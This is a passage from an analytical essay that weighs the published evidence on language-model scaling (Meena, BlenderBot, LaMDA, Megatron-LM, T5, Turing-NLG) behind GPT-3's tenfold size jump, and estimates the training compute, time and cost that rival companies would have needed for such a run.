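| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum reply length | 9.0 | 50% | 46% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, replies of at least 20 tokens | 9.0 | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, replies of at least 20 tokens | 8.6 | 67% | 66% |

The second and third rows describe the same trained model, so the perplexity is the same in both. Requiring longer replies turned a draw with Meena into a three-to-one win. Without the requirement, BlenderBot's replies averaged 9.5 tokens, about as short as Meena's, and people tend to find short replies dull. Beam search had done badly in Google's example, but it worked well once Facebook controlled the length of the replies.

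The effect of fine-tuning fits Google's finding better. From the first row to the third, perplexity fell by a third and BlenderBot's share of wins rose from 53% to 75%. Fine-tuning mattered more than size here, too. Even the fine-tuned 90-million-parameter model, about a thirtieth of Meena's size, beat Meena by 61% to 39% on the first question.

The largest model had the lowest perplexity but did less well against Meena on the first question than the 2.7-billion-parameter model did. When Roller and colleagues compared the two directly, the smaller one won 56% of the time. They concluded that the relation between perplexity and engaging conversation "is not straightforward". The evidence that the larger model was worse is weak, because Facebook used about 140 comparisons per pair in similar tests, and with that number a 56% win rate could easily be chance. But the result counts against a strong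 benefit from making the model 3.5 times larger.

Roller and colleagues found a clearer exception in another test. They built a small chatbot that first retrieved a human-written reply and then used it as a guide. Its perplexity was slightly higher than the ordinary version's (14.2 against 13.8), but raters significantly preferred it when neither chatbot had a minimum reply length. The difference in perplexity is small, so this does not refute a broad trend, but it shows that when two models are similar, the one with lower perplexity can be worse at conversation.

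Roller and colleagues also criticised Google's evaluation. Google had not released the model, the 1,477 contexts or the exact wording of its questions, so others could not repeat the test. In the published conversations, Google employees knew which chatbot they were talking to, and some typed "Hi Meena!" Facebook's test had weaknesses too. Its conversations were short and began with a greeting, so they rarely exposed ignorance or repetition, and being engaging is different from being sensible and specific. The BlenderBot results therefore show that Google's correlation can't be assumed to hold for other decoding methods and other qualities, but they don't show that it was wrong for SSA.

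### LaMDA and the limits of size

In *LaMDA*, a paper on Google's next chatbot, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of size more directly, using the same contexts as Meena. They trained decoder-only models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on conversations and web text, and tested each size before and after fine-tuning. The models without fine-tuning used almost the same sample-and-rank method as Meena, with 16 candidates.

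The researchers measured safety and groundedness as well as sensibleness and specificity. Safety is the share of replies that broke none of their rules against harm and bias. Groundedness is the share of replies with claims about the world that raters could confirm from an authoritative source, counting only replies that make such claims. All figures in the table are percentages, and SSA is the average of sensibleness and specificity.

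| Model | Sensible | Specific | SSA | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 46.5 | 61.6 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 8 billion, no fine-tuning | 79.1 | 46.5 | 62.8 | 87.5 | 47.1 |
| 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 80.2 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 88.0 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 93.5 | 64.6 |
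| 137 billion, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

Without fine-tuning, the largest model scored only 3.5 points higher on SSA than the smallest, though it was almost 70 times the size and trained for six times as many steps. Groundedness rose by 13 points, mostly between 8 and 137 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models can memorise more uncommon facts. Safety improved by about three points. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its SSA by almost 17 points, putting it well above the largest model without fine-tuning.

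Thoppilan and colleagues did not report perplexity for the three sizes, so their results do not directly test Google's earlier correlation. The largest model almost certainly had a lower perplexity than the others, given its size and longer training, but its conversation was only slightly better. With nearly the same decoding, Meena had scored an SSA of 74% on these contexts, nine points higher than the largest LaMDA model without fine-tuning, which was about fifty times Meena's size. The scores are not strictly comparable, because different raters judged the two chatbots and only half of LaMDA's training text was conversation. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that bigger models talk better.

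Fine-tuning helped so much because it gave the model a different goal. Pre-training rewards a model for matching its training text, which contains dull and offensive replies as well as good ones. Google collected 6,400 conversations in which crowd workers marked replies as sensible, specific or interesting, and trained LaMDA to predict these marks. LaMDA then ranked candidate replies by their predicted ratings, whereas Meena had ranked them by probability. Google also trained LaMDA on 800,000 conversation turns that the model had selected as good, and trained it to use a search system to make its claims more accurate.

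Going from 2 to 137 billion parameters added 7.4 points of SSA to the fine-tuned models, about twice the gain without fine-tuning. The largest fine-tuned model slightly exceeded the 82% that Adiwardana and colleagues had estimated for people on the same contexts. Chatbots had thus reached the human level that the Meena team had hoped for, but they needed human ratings to do so. Thoppilan and colleagues thought that a model without fine-tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters to match LaMDA's 92.3% for sensibleness.

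### How the finding has held up

Other researchers soon treated Meena's result as a general rule. *Low-Resource Adaptation of Open-Domain Generative Chatbots* (2021), for example, cites it to justify using perplexity as an automatic measure of chatbot quality. Even Thoppilan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Meena, wrote that the earlier study had found a strong correlation between model size and conversation quality, although it had measured the correlation between perplexity and quality.

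Recent studies mostly compare perplexity with task scores instead of human ratings of conversation. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) covers 50 models with 1 billion parameters each that differed in training data or objective. Perplexity was a misleading guide to which of two models would do better after fine-tuning, although it tracks performance well in studies that compare models of different sizes. This makes it harder to apply Meena's result to current chatbots, which developers now fine-tune heavily before release.

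Some recent work uses "perplexity" for a different measurement, in which one model scores text written by another. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can score very well. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) describes a model whose perplexity on this measure was 4.6 times lower than a competitor's, though an AI judge rated its text no better. Its output often repeated chunks of sensible sentences. Such results do not contradict Google's, because Meena's perplexity measured how well the model predicted people's messages.

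Evidence on individual tasks is more relevant to the bet behind GPT-3. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that the average loss can fall along a smooth curve while some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. They trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from the records of earlier training runs, and its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. Task performance is therefore fairly predictable, but predicting it takes more information than a single average loss, which was all that OpenAI's 2020 scaling law provided.

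## How much did the four results together support a tenfold jump?

OpenAI used three of the four models in its argument for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues list recent transformer language models by size: 100 million parameters (GPT), 300 million (BERT), 1.5 billion (GPT-2), 8 billion (Megatron-LM), 11 billion (T5) and 17 billion (Turing-NLG). They write that each increase improved generated text, performance on other language tasks, or both, and that loss falls smoothly with scale and correlates with performance on many tasks. Since few-shot prompting draws on skills stored in the parameters, they thought few-shot performance might improve just as strongly with scale.

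The four results are good evidence that larger models had performed better so far, and weaker evidence that the gains would continue through another tenfold increase in size. They provide almost no evidence about few-shot prompting, which none of the four teams had measured.

### A list of unlike models

Progress was less orderly than the list of sizes suggests. NVIDIA tested its 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM model on WikiText-103 and LAMBADA, while Google fine-tuned T5 and tested it on GLUE, SuperGLUE and other tasks. The two models shared no test, so nobody had measured an improvement from 8 to 11 billion parameters. The like-for-like evidence came from comparisons within the Megatron-LM and T5 families and, more loosely, from comparing GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG.

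The list also leaves out sparse models, which Brown and colleagues mention elsewhere had already reached 100 billion parameters. A tenfold jump in size was therefore new only for dense models, where it also meant about ten times the computation per token.

Meena is also missing, and the paper does not cite it. This is odd because the argument depends on a link between loss and useful performance, and only Google's Meena team, of the four, had compared perplexity with people's judgements.

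Lower loss could plausibly lead to better few-shot prompting because ordinary text sometimes contains the same small task several times in a row, such as a list of words with their translations. A model that learns the pattern from the first few entries predicts the rest better, so training rewards this ability. But loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are not part of such a list. A larger model could therefore lower its loss by learning more facts and phrases while hardly improving at picking up new tasks.

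### How independent were the results?

Four favourable results are most convincing when each could have failed for its own reasons. The Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG results were far from independent in this way. NVIDIA used GPT-2's design and training task, and its training text included OpenWebText, a public imitation of the collection OpenAI had used. Microsoft then used NVIDIA's code, type of data, batch size, number of steps and starting learning rate. Both companies reported results on the same two tests, and if training on Wikipedia inflated one company's WikiText-103 score, it probably inflated the other's.

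Because Microsoft changed so little, its result is also better evidence of the effect of size than a comparison of two unrelated models would be. It is a useful measurement of one more doubling in size, but it adds little evidence that scaling works for other designs or kinds of text.

T5 and Meena provide more assurance that the gains did not come from a quirk of GPT-2's design or of WikiText-103. Google trained T5, an encoder-decoder, to fill gaps in cleaned web pages and evaluated it after fine-tuning. It trained Meena on social-media conversations and had people rate the replies. The results were still not fully independent, since T5 and Meena both came from Google and all four models were transformers or close variants that learned by predicting text. Any limit inherent in that method would eventually affect all of them.

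### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much this overlap could matter. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The probabilities in this illustration are invented.

Suppose the claim that gains from size would continue up to 175 billion parameters starts at even odds, and each project had an 80% chance of a favourable result if the claim was true and a 40% chance if it was false. Each favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which means it doubles the odds. Four independent results would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the last three were exact copies of the first, they would add nothing, and the odds would stay at 2 to 1, or 67%.

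For cases in between, let *r* be the chance that a later project simply repeats the outcome of the first, rather than having an independent chance of success. The combined ratio for four favourable results is:

2 × [(r + 0.8(1 − r)) / (r + 0.4(1 − r))]³

| Chance that each later result repeats the first | Odds after four favourable results | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 16 to 1 | 94% |
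| 50% | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 90% (near-copies) | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 100% (exact copies) | 2 to 1 | 67% |

If *r* is 90% for Turing-NLG and 50% for T5 and Meena, the odds come to about 3.4 to 1. That raises confidence meaningfully, but much less than odds of 16 to 1 would.

The likelihood ratio of 2 may be too high. A model five times larger than GPT-2 could easily have outperformed it even if the gains were going to stop at 50 billion parameters. Another way to estimate the strength of the evidence is to measure how much of the range from GPT-2 to GPT-3 the four models covered. That range is 6.9 doublings in parameter count, and Turing-NLG was 3.5 doublings above GPT-2. If the gains were going to stop somewhere in the range, with every doubling equally likely to be the last, they had a 49% chance of lasting to Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. If they were not going to stop before 175 billion,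 the chance was 100%.

On these assumptions, the combined evidence favours the claim by about 2 to 1, regardless of how many models produced it. Turing-NLG contributes, despite being a near-copy, because it extended the range. If the range had ended at Megatron-LM's 8.3 billion parameters, the ratio would have been only 1.6 to 1.

Even if the four results were fully independent, they would be only weak evidence that few-shot prompting would work in a much larger model. Good perplexity or fine-tuned test scores were nearly as likely whether or not such a model would learn well from prompts. If each result had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, all four together would move even odds only to about 1.5 to 1.

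### What could have counted against scaling

Each project could have produced evidence against larger models:

| Model | Result that would have counted against scaling | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | The 8.3-billion-parameter version predicts text no better than the 2.5-billion one | Perplexity fell from 12.8 to 10.8 |
| T5 | The largest version scores no higher than the next largest | It scored higher on GLUE and SuperGLUE, but hardly improved at translation into Romanian |
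| Meena | People see no benefit from lower perplexity | Versions with lower perplexity got better ratings |
| Turing-NLG | Doubling the size brings no gain | The gain was real but smaller than the scaling law predicted |

NVIDIA's experiments with BERT came closest to a negative result. If Shoeybi and colleagues had stopped when their larger model became unstable, they would have confirmed Google's finding that a larger BERT performed worse.

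Google's ALBERT team dropped its failed enlargement of BERT from the final version of its paper. If labs publish their successes and leave out their failures, readers will see a run of successes however common failures are, and each success is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone reading the four announcements in early 2020 could not tell how many large models had failed, if any.

The projects shared two other limits. None of the teams fitted a curve of performance against size that could be extended to larger models. Google fitted a line for Meena, but it related human ratings to perplexity and so did not predict what a larger model would achieve. No team trained a model with more than 17 billion parameters, so all four results were compatible with gains stopping at 30 or 100 billion.

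### What the scaling law added

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the scaling curve that the four results lacked. Their trend in model size spanned more than six orders of magnitude, and they saw no sign of deviation at its upper end. Extending the trend from 17 to 175 billion parameters gave a fall in loss of about 16%, if there was enough text. That fall in loss would lower Turing-NLG's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 10.2 to about 7.0.

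"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting, which works out to about 5.5 times as much for a tenfold increase. A shortage of text could therefore explain much of Turing-NLG's disappointing gain.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data. Loss was higher there by a roughly constant amount, but it fell along with the loss on familiar text. This made the forecast more useful, because the gains were not limited to one collection of web pages. Some support also came from outside OpenAI. Brown and colleagues cite earlier studies that had found similar smooth trends, including *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2017) by Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu.

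The scaling law's weakness was that its largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The four projects helped most by adding results up to 17 billion, which, measured in doublings, is about halfway from 1.5 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion. Their results didn't show how quickly loss falls as models grow, but the law had estimated that rate from smaller models. Together, the law and the four projects supported the prediction that a larger model would have lower loss much better than either did alone.

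The forecast held when Brown and colleagues extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude in training compute. They found "only a slight (if any) departure" from the trend, though they thought the curve might be bending a little. They could not compare GPT-3 with Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG on WikiText-103, because its training data contained the Wikipedia-based tests in full.

### What GPT-3's smaller versions could do

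OpenAI's smaller models indirectly show whether few-shot ability was already visible at the size of Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG. Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes, and the most relevant are the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, because Megatron-LM falls between them and Turing-NLG is slightly larger than the bigger one.

The table shows scores without examples in the prompt before the arrow and with examples after it. TriviaQA is the set of quiz questions that Google also used to test T5's memory. The addition problems take the form "What is 48 plus 76?", and the model must give the exact answer. In the last task, the model must recover a word with a random symbol or space between all its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The prompts contained 64 examples for TriviaQA, 32 for SuperGLUE, 50 for addition and 100 for symbol removal.

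| Task | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (%) | 31.3 → 42.3 | 38.7 → 51.6 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| SuperGLUE (average score) | 50.1 → 64.3 | 52.3 → 63.6 | 54.4 → 66.9 | 58.2 → 73.2 |
| Two-digit addition (%) | 1.1 → 8.9 | 2.5 → 11.9 | 15.4 → 55.5 | 76.9 → 100 |
| Three-digit addition (%) | 0.1 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 1.4 → 8.4 | 34.2 → 80.4 |
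| Symbol removal (%) | 0.1 → 6.6 | 0.4 → 11.0 | 0.9 → 27.3 | 8.3 → 67.2 |

On TriviaQA, models with far fewer than 17 billion parameters showed clear few-shot ability. With examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the 13-billion one without them, so adding examples helped about as much as a fivefold increase in size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached 51.6%, just above the 50.1% that T5-11B had scored after fine-tuning on TriviaQA questions. The gain from examples grew from 11 points at 2.7 billion parameters to almost 16 at 13 billion, then shrank to 7 at 175 billion because the largest model already did well without them.

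The SuperGLUE gains are less impressive than they look. One of its tasks, WiC, tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without examples, every model scored zero, presumably because it couldn't handle the form of the question. With examples, the models scored between 50% and 55%, when guessing would give 50%. That change accounts for roughly half of the few-shot gain in the SuperGLUE average at each size in the table. On this task, the examples seem to have taught the models how to answer, but not which answer was right.

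Symbol removal is better evidence that a model can pick up a task from its prompt, since ordinary web text is unlikely to contain many words with symbols inserted in them. The 13-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 1% of the problems without examples and 27% with them. Brown and colleagues were still unsure how often GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt and how often it recognised one from training. For arithmetic, they could at least rule out simple copying, because they searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17.

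A lab also could not have predicted GPT-3's score on three-digit addition from the scores of smaller models. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got about 1% of the sums right and the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, while GPT-3 got 80%. Someone who tested a model of Turing-NLG's size would have seen that prompting worked, but could not have told which further abilities a tenfold increase would bring.

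People's ability to recognise machine-written news followed a similar pattern. Brown and colleagues asked participants whether short articles were written by people or by the team's models. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 62% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 55% for the 13-billion one and 52% for GPT-3, so most of the gain in plausible writing had come by 13 billion parameters.

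### Would Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG have done as well?

GPT-3's smaller versions are imperfect stand-ins for Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG. OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models on almost twice as many tokens, from a different mixture of text. Their input window was also twice as long as the sequences used to train the other two models, which could have fit only about half as many examples.

On LAMBADA without examples, Megatron-LM scored slightly below OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model, and Turing-NLG scored between the 2.7- and 6.7-billion ones. The first column of the table may therefore be a better guide to these two models' abilities than the third. It may be too pessimistic, because training on books probably helped OpenAI's models on LAMBADA. But even in the first column, examples add 11 points on TriviaQA. Half as many examples might also have been enough to show an effect, because one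 example raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 41.8% to 51.3%.

So researchers could probably have found few-shot ability in early 2020, at least for factual questions. OpenAI had already shown the method by using prompts to set tasks for GPT-2, and trying it on a finished model would have taken far less compute than training one. Researchers at NVIDIA and Microsoft were best placed to try, since neither company had released its largest model. Google had released T5 but had trained it to fill gaps in text, and Brown and colleagues still described few-shot prompting of such models as a subject for future research.

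### A pessimist who expected 100 billion

Some well-informed readers of this evidence expected the gains to run out. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay written in the month of GPT-3's release and added to later, the writer Gwern recalls expecting GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters. Gwern also thought that Meena, Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and two other projects showed the scaling curves starting to bend, "the scaling papers notwithstanding", and that going beyond 100 billion might therefore be hard to justify.

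Gwern wrote this recollection after the event, but it is more believable because an enthusiast for scaling is admitting an error. It shows that someone could know both the four results and the scaling law and still read the results as a warning. Gwern expected OpenAI to build a model about six times larger than Turing-NLG, but doubted that the results would justify another step after that.

After GPT-3 appeared, *The Scaling Hypothesis* stated a little more confidently than OpenAI did that the curves were still not bending. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that these abilities would appear at this size.

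However, the essay overstates how far loss fell. It puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concludes that loss halved. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, but the formula behind the 1.73 appears to use natural logarithms, as Kaplan and colleagues do. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so loss fell by about a quarter. If a fall of that size accompanied such a large change in what the model could do, even an accurate forecast of loss was a poor guide to GPT-3's abilities.

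### Tenfold, or only the next doubling?

The strongest case for the jump starts with how far dense language models had already scaled. They had grown 170-fold from GPT to Turing-NLG, and larger ones had kept improving when their developers built them properly. A formula predicted the next fall in loss and accounted for Turing-NLG's small gain. Even a one-in-three chance of producing a model that could do new tasks from a prompt might have justified the expense, if such a model was valuable enough. If few-shot prompting had disappointed, OpenAI could still have fine-tuned GPT-3 for individual tasks.

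The case for caution is that a lab could have scaled up in steps. With the same amount of training text, a 35-billion-parameter model needs about a fifth of GPT-3's compute. A lab could have trained one, checked its loss and its response to prompts, and stopped if either was disappointing. Training models with 35 and 70 billion parameters before the full-sized one would have added about 60% to the total compute. That is a large addition, but smaller than the compute needed for a second attempt after a failed 175-billion-parameter run. BERT's design had broken down when a lab little more than doubled its size, and OpenAI's own estimate of where the scaling law might fail included 175 billion parameters.

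But another doubling might have shown very little. The law predicts that each doubling lowers loss by only 5%, and differences in text or training schedule can hide a change that small, as they may have done with Turing-NLG. A series of models trained on the same text is much more informative, and OpenAI built one for GPT-3. If its researchers finished the smaller models first, they had seen few-shot ability improve with size up to 13 billion parameters before they committed to the largest, and their decision was less risky than the public evidence suggests.

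The four published results and the scaling law indicated that a model with 175 billion parameters would most likely have a lower loss. They did not show that the lower loss would be worth the cost of a tenfold jump, which depended mainly on how well the model would perform with few-shot prompting. NVIDIA and Microsoft could have tested few-shot prompting on models they already had, and a good result would have strengthened the case for a larger model more than another record on WikiText-103 would.

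## Could these companies have afforded a training run of GPT-3's size?

Google and Microsoft could have afforded a training run of GPT-3's size in early 2020. NVIDIA probably could have too, though it would have needed about three times as many processors as it used for Megatron-LM. Parameter counts don't show this because they leave out how long each model trained. Meena used the most training compute of the four projects, even though it had the fewest parameters.

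### The four models by training compute

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give compute and energy figures for T5, Meena and GPT-3. Most of the team worked at Google, so for the two Google models they could multiply the measured speed of each processor by the number of processors and the training time. For Megatron-LM, the formula of six operations per parameter per token gave 7.8 × 10²¹. Turing-NLG trained on the same number of tokens, so the formula gives:

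Turing-NLG: 6 × 17 × 10⁹ × 157 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10²²

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's | Processors | Days | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 2.5% | 512 V100s | 9 | not published |
| Turing-NLG | 1.6 × 10²² | 5% | 256 V100s | not published | not published |
| T5-11B | 4.05 × 10²² | 13% | 512 TPU v3s | 20 | 86 |
| Meena | 1.12 × 10²³ | 36% | 1,024 TPU v3s | 30 | 232 |
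| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 100% | 10,000 V100s (assumed) | 14.8 (assumed) | 1,287 |

The TPU v3 is a processor that Google designed for neural networks. Each chip has two cores, so the 1,024 chips used to train Meena are the 2,048 cores reported in Google's paper.

GPT-3's processor count and training time are less certain than the rest of its row. OpenAI published the total number of operations and told Patterson and colleagues that each V100 sustained 24.6 teraFLOP/s. Patterson and colleagues took the figure of 10,000 GPUs from an NVIDIA press release and calculated that training on that many would take 14.8 days. But Brown and colleagues write that they trained on "part of" Microsoft's cluster, so the real run may have used fewer GPUs for longer. This doesn't affect the energy estimate, because a tenth of the GPUs running for ten times as long would use the same energy.

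The shares are also approximate, because calculated operation counts can differ from measured ones. Brown and colleagues calculated that training T5-11B took 3.3 × 10²² operations, leaving out the attention calculations, while Google's measurements imply about 23% more. An error of that size would not change the order of the models.

GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG and used about 20 times the compute, since OpenAI also trained it on nearly twice as many tokens. But it used only 2.8 times as much compute as Google's Meena, so despite the large increase in parameters, it was a moderate step up from a training run Google had already done.

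### A small model trained for a long time

Google trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in December 2019, five months before OpenAI published GPT-3. The training run used more than a third as much compute as GPT-3's and went through its 61 billion tokens of training data 164 times.

This is possible because training compute depends on the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A lab with a fixed budget can double one if it halves the other. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with RoBERTa-Large, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for much longer than the original. It has 355 million parameters and trained on about 2 trillion tokens. OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is more than seven times larger but trained on 300 billion tokens, so the two runs used about the same compute.

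Meena is almost the same size as that version of GPT-3, yet Google used 23 times as much compute to train it. The same budget could have paid for any of these:

- **2.6 billion parameters:** about 10 trillion tokens, as Google chose for Meena
- **62 billion parameters:** 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3
- **175 billion parameters:** 107 billion tokens, about a third as many as GPT-3

The second and third options assume a decoder-only model. Meena is an encoder-decoder, so the formula would give about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for it, more than Google measured.

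OpenAI's scaling-law formula for limited text predicts that a 62-billion-parameter model would have had a loss more than a tenth lower than Meena's, even if Google had trained it on the same conversations and gone through them only five times. This forecast is rough because OpenAI fitted the formula to much smaller models trained on web pages.

Memory helps explain why the Meena team trained a small model for so long. A TPU v3 core has 16 GB, and Adiwardana and colleagues used the largest model they could fit, which left room for only eight training examples per core at a time. They also kept the vocabulary to 8,000 tokens, partly so that larger models would fit. Once the model filled a core, they could use extra compute only for more training. Google did have software for dividing a model among cores, which T5-11B needed because it is far too large to fit on one.

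Much of the extra training may have achieved little. Adiwardana and colleagues report a perplexity of 10.2 both for their best model and for their largest Evolved Transformer after 738,000 steps. At about one second per step, those steps would have taken less than nine days. If both figures describe the same run, the other three weeks of training barely improved its perplexity.

Training a smaller model for longer can still make commercial sense because, as the T5 team had pointed out, it is cheaper to use. The saving could be large for a popular chatbot. GPT-3 has 67 times as many parameters as Meena, and Patterson and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that 80–90% of machine-learning work is running models rather than training them.

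### How long would GPT-3 have taken?

Google's measurements make it possible to estimate how long the Meena processors would have needed for GPT-3. Each chip sustained 42.3 teraFLOP/s, so together they performed about 4.33 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

3.14 × 10²³ / 4.33 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 7.25 million seconds ≈ 84 days

Google would therefore have needed the same machine for just under three months instead of one.

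Training GPT-3 on NVIDIA's 512 GPUs would have taken much longer. It would have taken about 240 days at the 15.1 petaFLOP/s that Shoeybi and colleagues report for Megatron-LM. That estimate is optimistic, because the 15.1 petaFLOP/s appears to include recomputing activations, which GPT-3's compute total leaves out. The useful rate over Megatron-LM's nine-day run was about 9.9 petaFLOP/s. At that rate, GPT-3 would have taken about a year.

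Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on an even smaller system. NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model* describes 16 servers with 16 V100s each. At the 41.4 teraFLOP/s per GPU that Microsoft's researchers reported, those GPUs would have needed more than 11 months for a training run of GPT-3's size.

A lab could shorten the run by using more processors. At OpenAI's speed of 24.6 teraFLOP/s per GPU, finishing in 90 days would take about 1,640 V100s, just over three times as many as NVIDIA used for Megatron-LM.

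These estimates cover only the arithmetic of one successful run, and several things could have made the real project slower or more expensive:

- **Memory:** At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3 needs 2.8 TB before counting activations. Google's 1,024 chips had about 33 TB in total and NVIDIA's 512 GPUs about 16 TB, so there was enough memory overall. The difficulty was dividing the model among so many processors without making them wait for one another. Meena's speed comes from a model that fits on a single core, and a divided model could run more slowly. T5-11B ran slightly faster per chip than Meena, but it is only a sixteenth of GPT-3's size.
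- **Failures:** Over three months, faulty hardware or unstable training could cost days or weeks, and a serious mistake could waste the whole run. OpenAI judged retraining GPT-3 too expensive even after finding the bug that had left test passages in its training text.
- **Trial runs:** By the operation counts that Brown and colleagues give, the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 added only 14% to the compute of the largest. They do not report how much OpenAI spent on other experiments. Patterson and colleagues mention a Google project on finding efficient network designs in which exploration took about as much compute as the final training.
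- **Competing users:** Meena occupied a full TPU v3 pod, Google's name for a group of connected chips that work as one supercomputer. Keeping the pod for another 54 days would have meant denying it to other teams.

Of these, only competition for machines depends on a company's priorities. The others are engineering risks that OpenAI also faced, and they mean a realistic schedule would be longer than 84 days.

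### What it would have cost

*OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, by Li at the GPU vendor Lambda, gives an often-quoted estimate that training GPT-3 would take 355 years on a single V100 and cost $4.6 million on the cheapest cloud service available. This assumes that the GPU sustains about 28 teraFLOP/s. At the 24.6 teraFLOP/s that OpenAI later reported, the run would take about 405 GPU-years and cost about $5.2 million.

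An estimate of T5's cost points to a higher figure. In April 2020, before OpenAI published GPT-3, the language-technology company AI21 Labs released *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, which puts a single run of T5-11B at "well above $1.3 million" at list prices. If cost rises in proportion to compute, the same prices imply at least $3.6 million for Meena and at least $10 million for GPT-3. A range of $5 million to $10 million is therefore reasonable for GPT-3's final run at cloud prices, though it could have cost more at list prices.

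The whole project would have cost more than a single training run. AI21 Labs estimated that T5 might have cost $10 million in total, assuming two or three runs of the largest model and hundreds of smaller ones. That is nearly eight times the estimated cost of a single run. If experiments and failed attempts made GPT-3's total two to eight times the cost of its final run, the computing bill would be about $10 million to $80 million.

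The upper end is probably too high for a company with its own data centres. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) says cloud prices tend to overstate what developers pay, because most own their hardware or negotiate private rates. Computing hardware is also only part of the cost. In the paper's breakdown of four large models, including GPT-3, staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs when shares given to employees were included, and energy for 2–6%.

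Judging by Google's electricity use, a training run of GPT-3's size would have been a small project for the company. Google used 12.2 million MWh in 2019, according to Patterson and colleagues. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, about 0.01% of that, or what Google used in 55 minutes. Google's chips did more work per unit of energy than OpenAI's V100s, and at Meena's efficiency the run would have taken about 650 MWh. Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, but the same is true of Google's other computing, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to rough scale.

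By 2021 Google was also offering outside researchers free use of TPUs with a combined speed of about 500 petaFLOP/s. If that figure is a theoretical maximum and the chips ran as efficiently as Meena's did, they could have completed GPT-3's training in about three weeks.

### Where compute was an obstacle

Google had enough processors for a training run of GPT-3's size, and it had already run them for a month on a single model. A lack of compute can't explain why it didn't train a model like GPT-3, though the way it divided its compute among teams might.

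Microsoft as a company could just as clearly have afforded such a run, since it provided the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. One Microsoft research group trained Turing-NLG on 256 GPUs, and that group may not have had access to a much larger system.

Compute was a more serious obstacle for NVIDIA. GPT-3 required 40 times as much compute as Megatron-LM, which would have kept the 512 GPUs NVIDIA had used busy for most of a year. But NVIDIA made the V100 itself, and even renting enough of them from the cheapest cloud provider would have cost only around $5 million for the final run. NVIDIA would have had to set aside a much larger cluster for a single experiment, and that depended more on its priorities than on money.

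The price was a barrier for smaller organisations. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* mentions that people were already discussing models with 100 billion parameters, but doubts that many companies, especially startups, could afford even T5. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's machines, and its decision not to retrain GPT-3 after finding the bug is the clearest sign of a tight compute budget at any of the four companies.

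## Why did Google not train a GPT-3 first?

Google had invented the transformer, owned enough chips for a run of GPT-3's size, and had trained T5 and Meena by early 2020. People have given five main explanations for why it went no further: it spread its chips across too many researchers, its leaders did not believe strongly enough in scale, it was afraid to release chatbots, large models cost too much to run for search users, and its researchers preferred sparse models. The evidence best supports a narrow version of the second. Google's researchers knew that larger models did better, but few seem to have expected a large model to pick up tasks from its prompt, and nobody in charge took chips from other projects to find out.

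Most of the testimony comes from memory. The technical papers and one outsider's diagnosis date from the time, but the insiders spoke between 2023 and 2025, when everyone knew which approach had succeeded.

### One credit each

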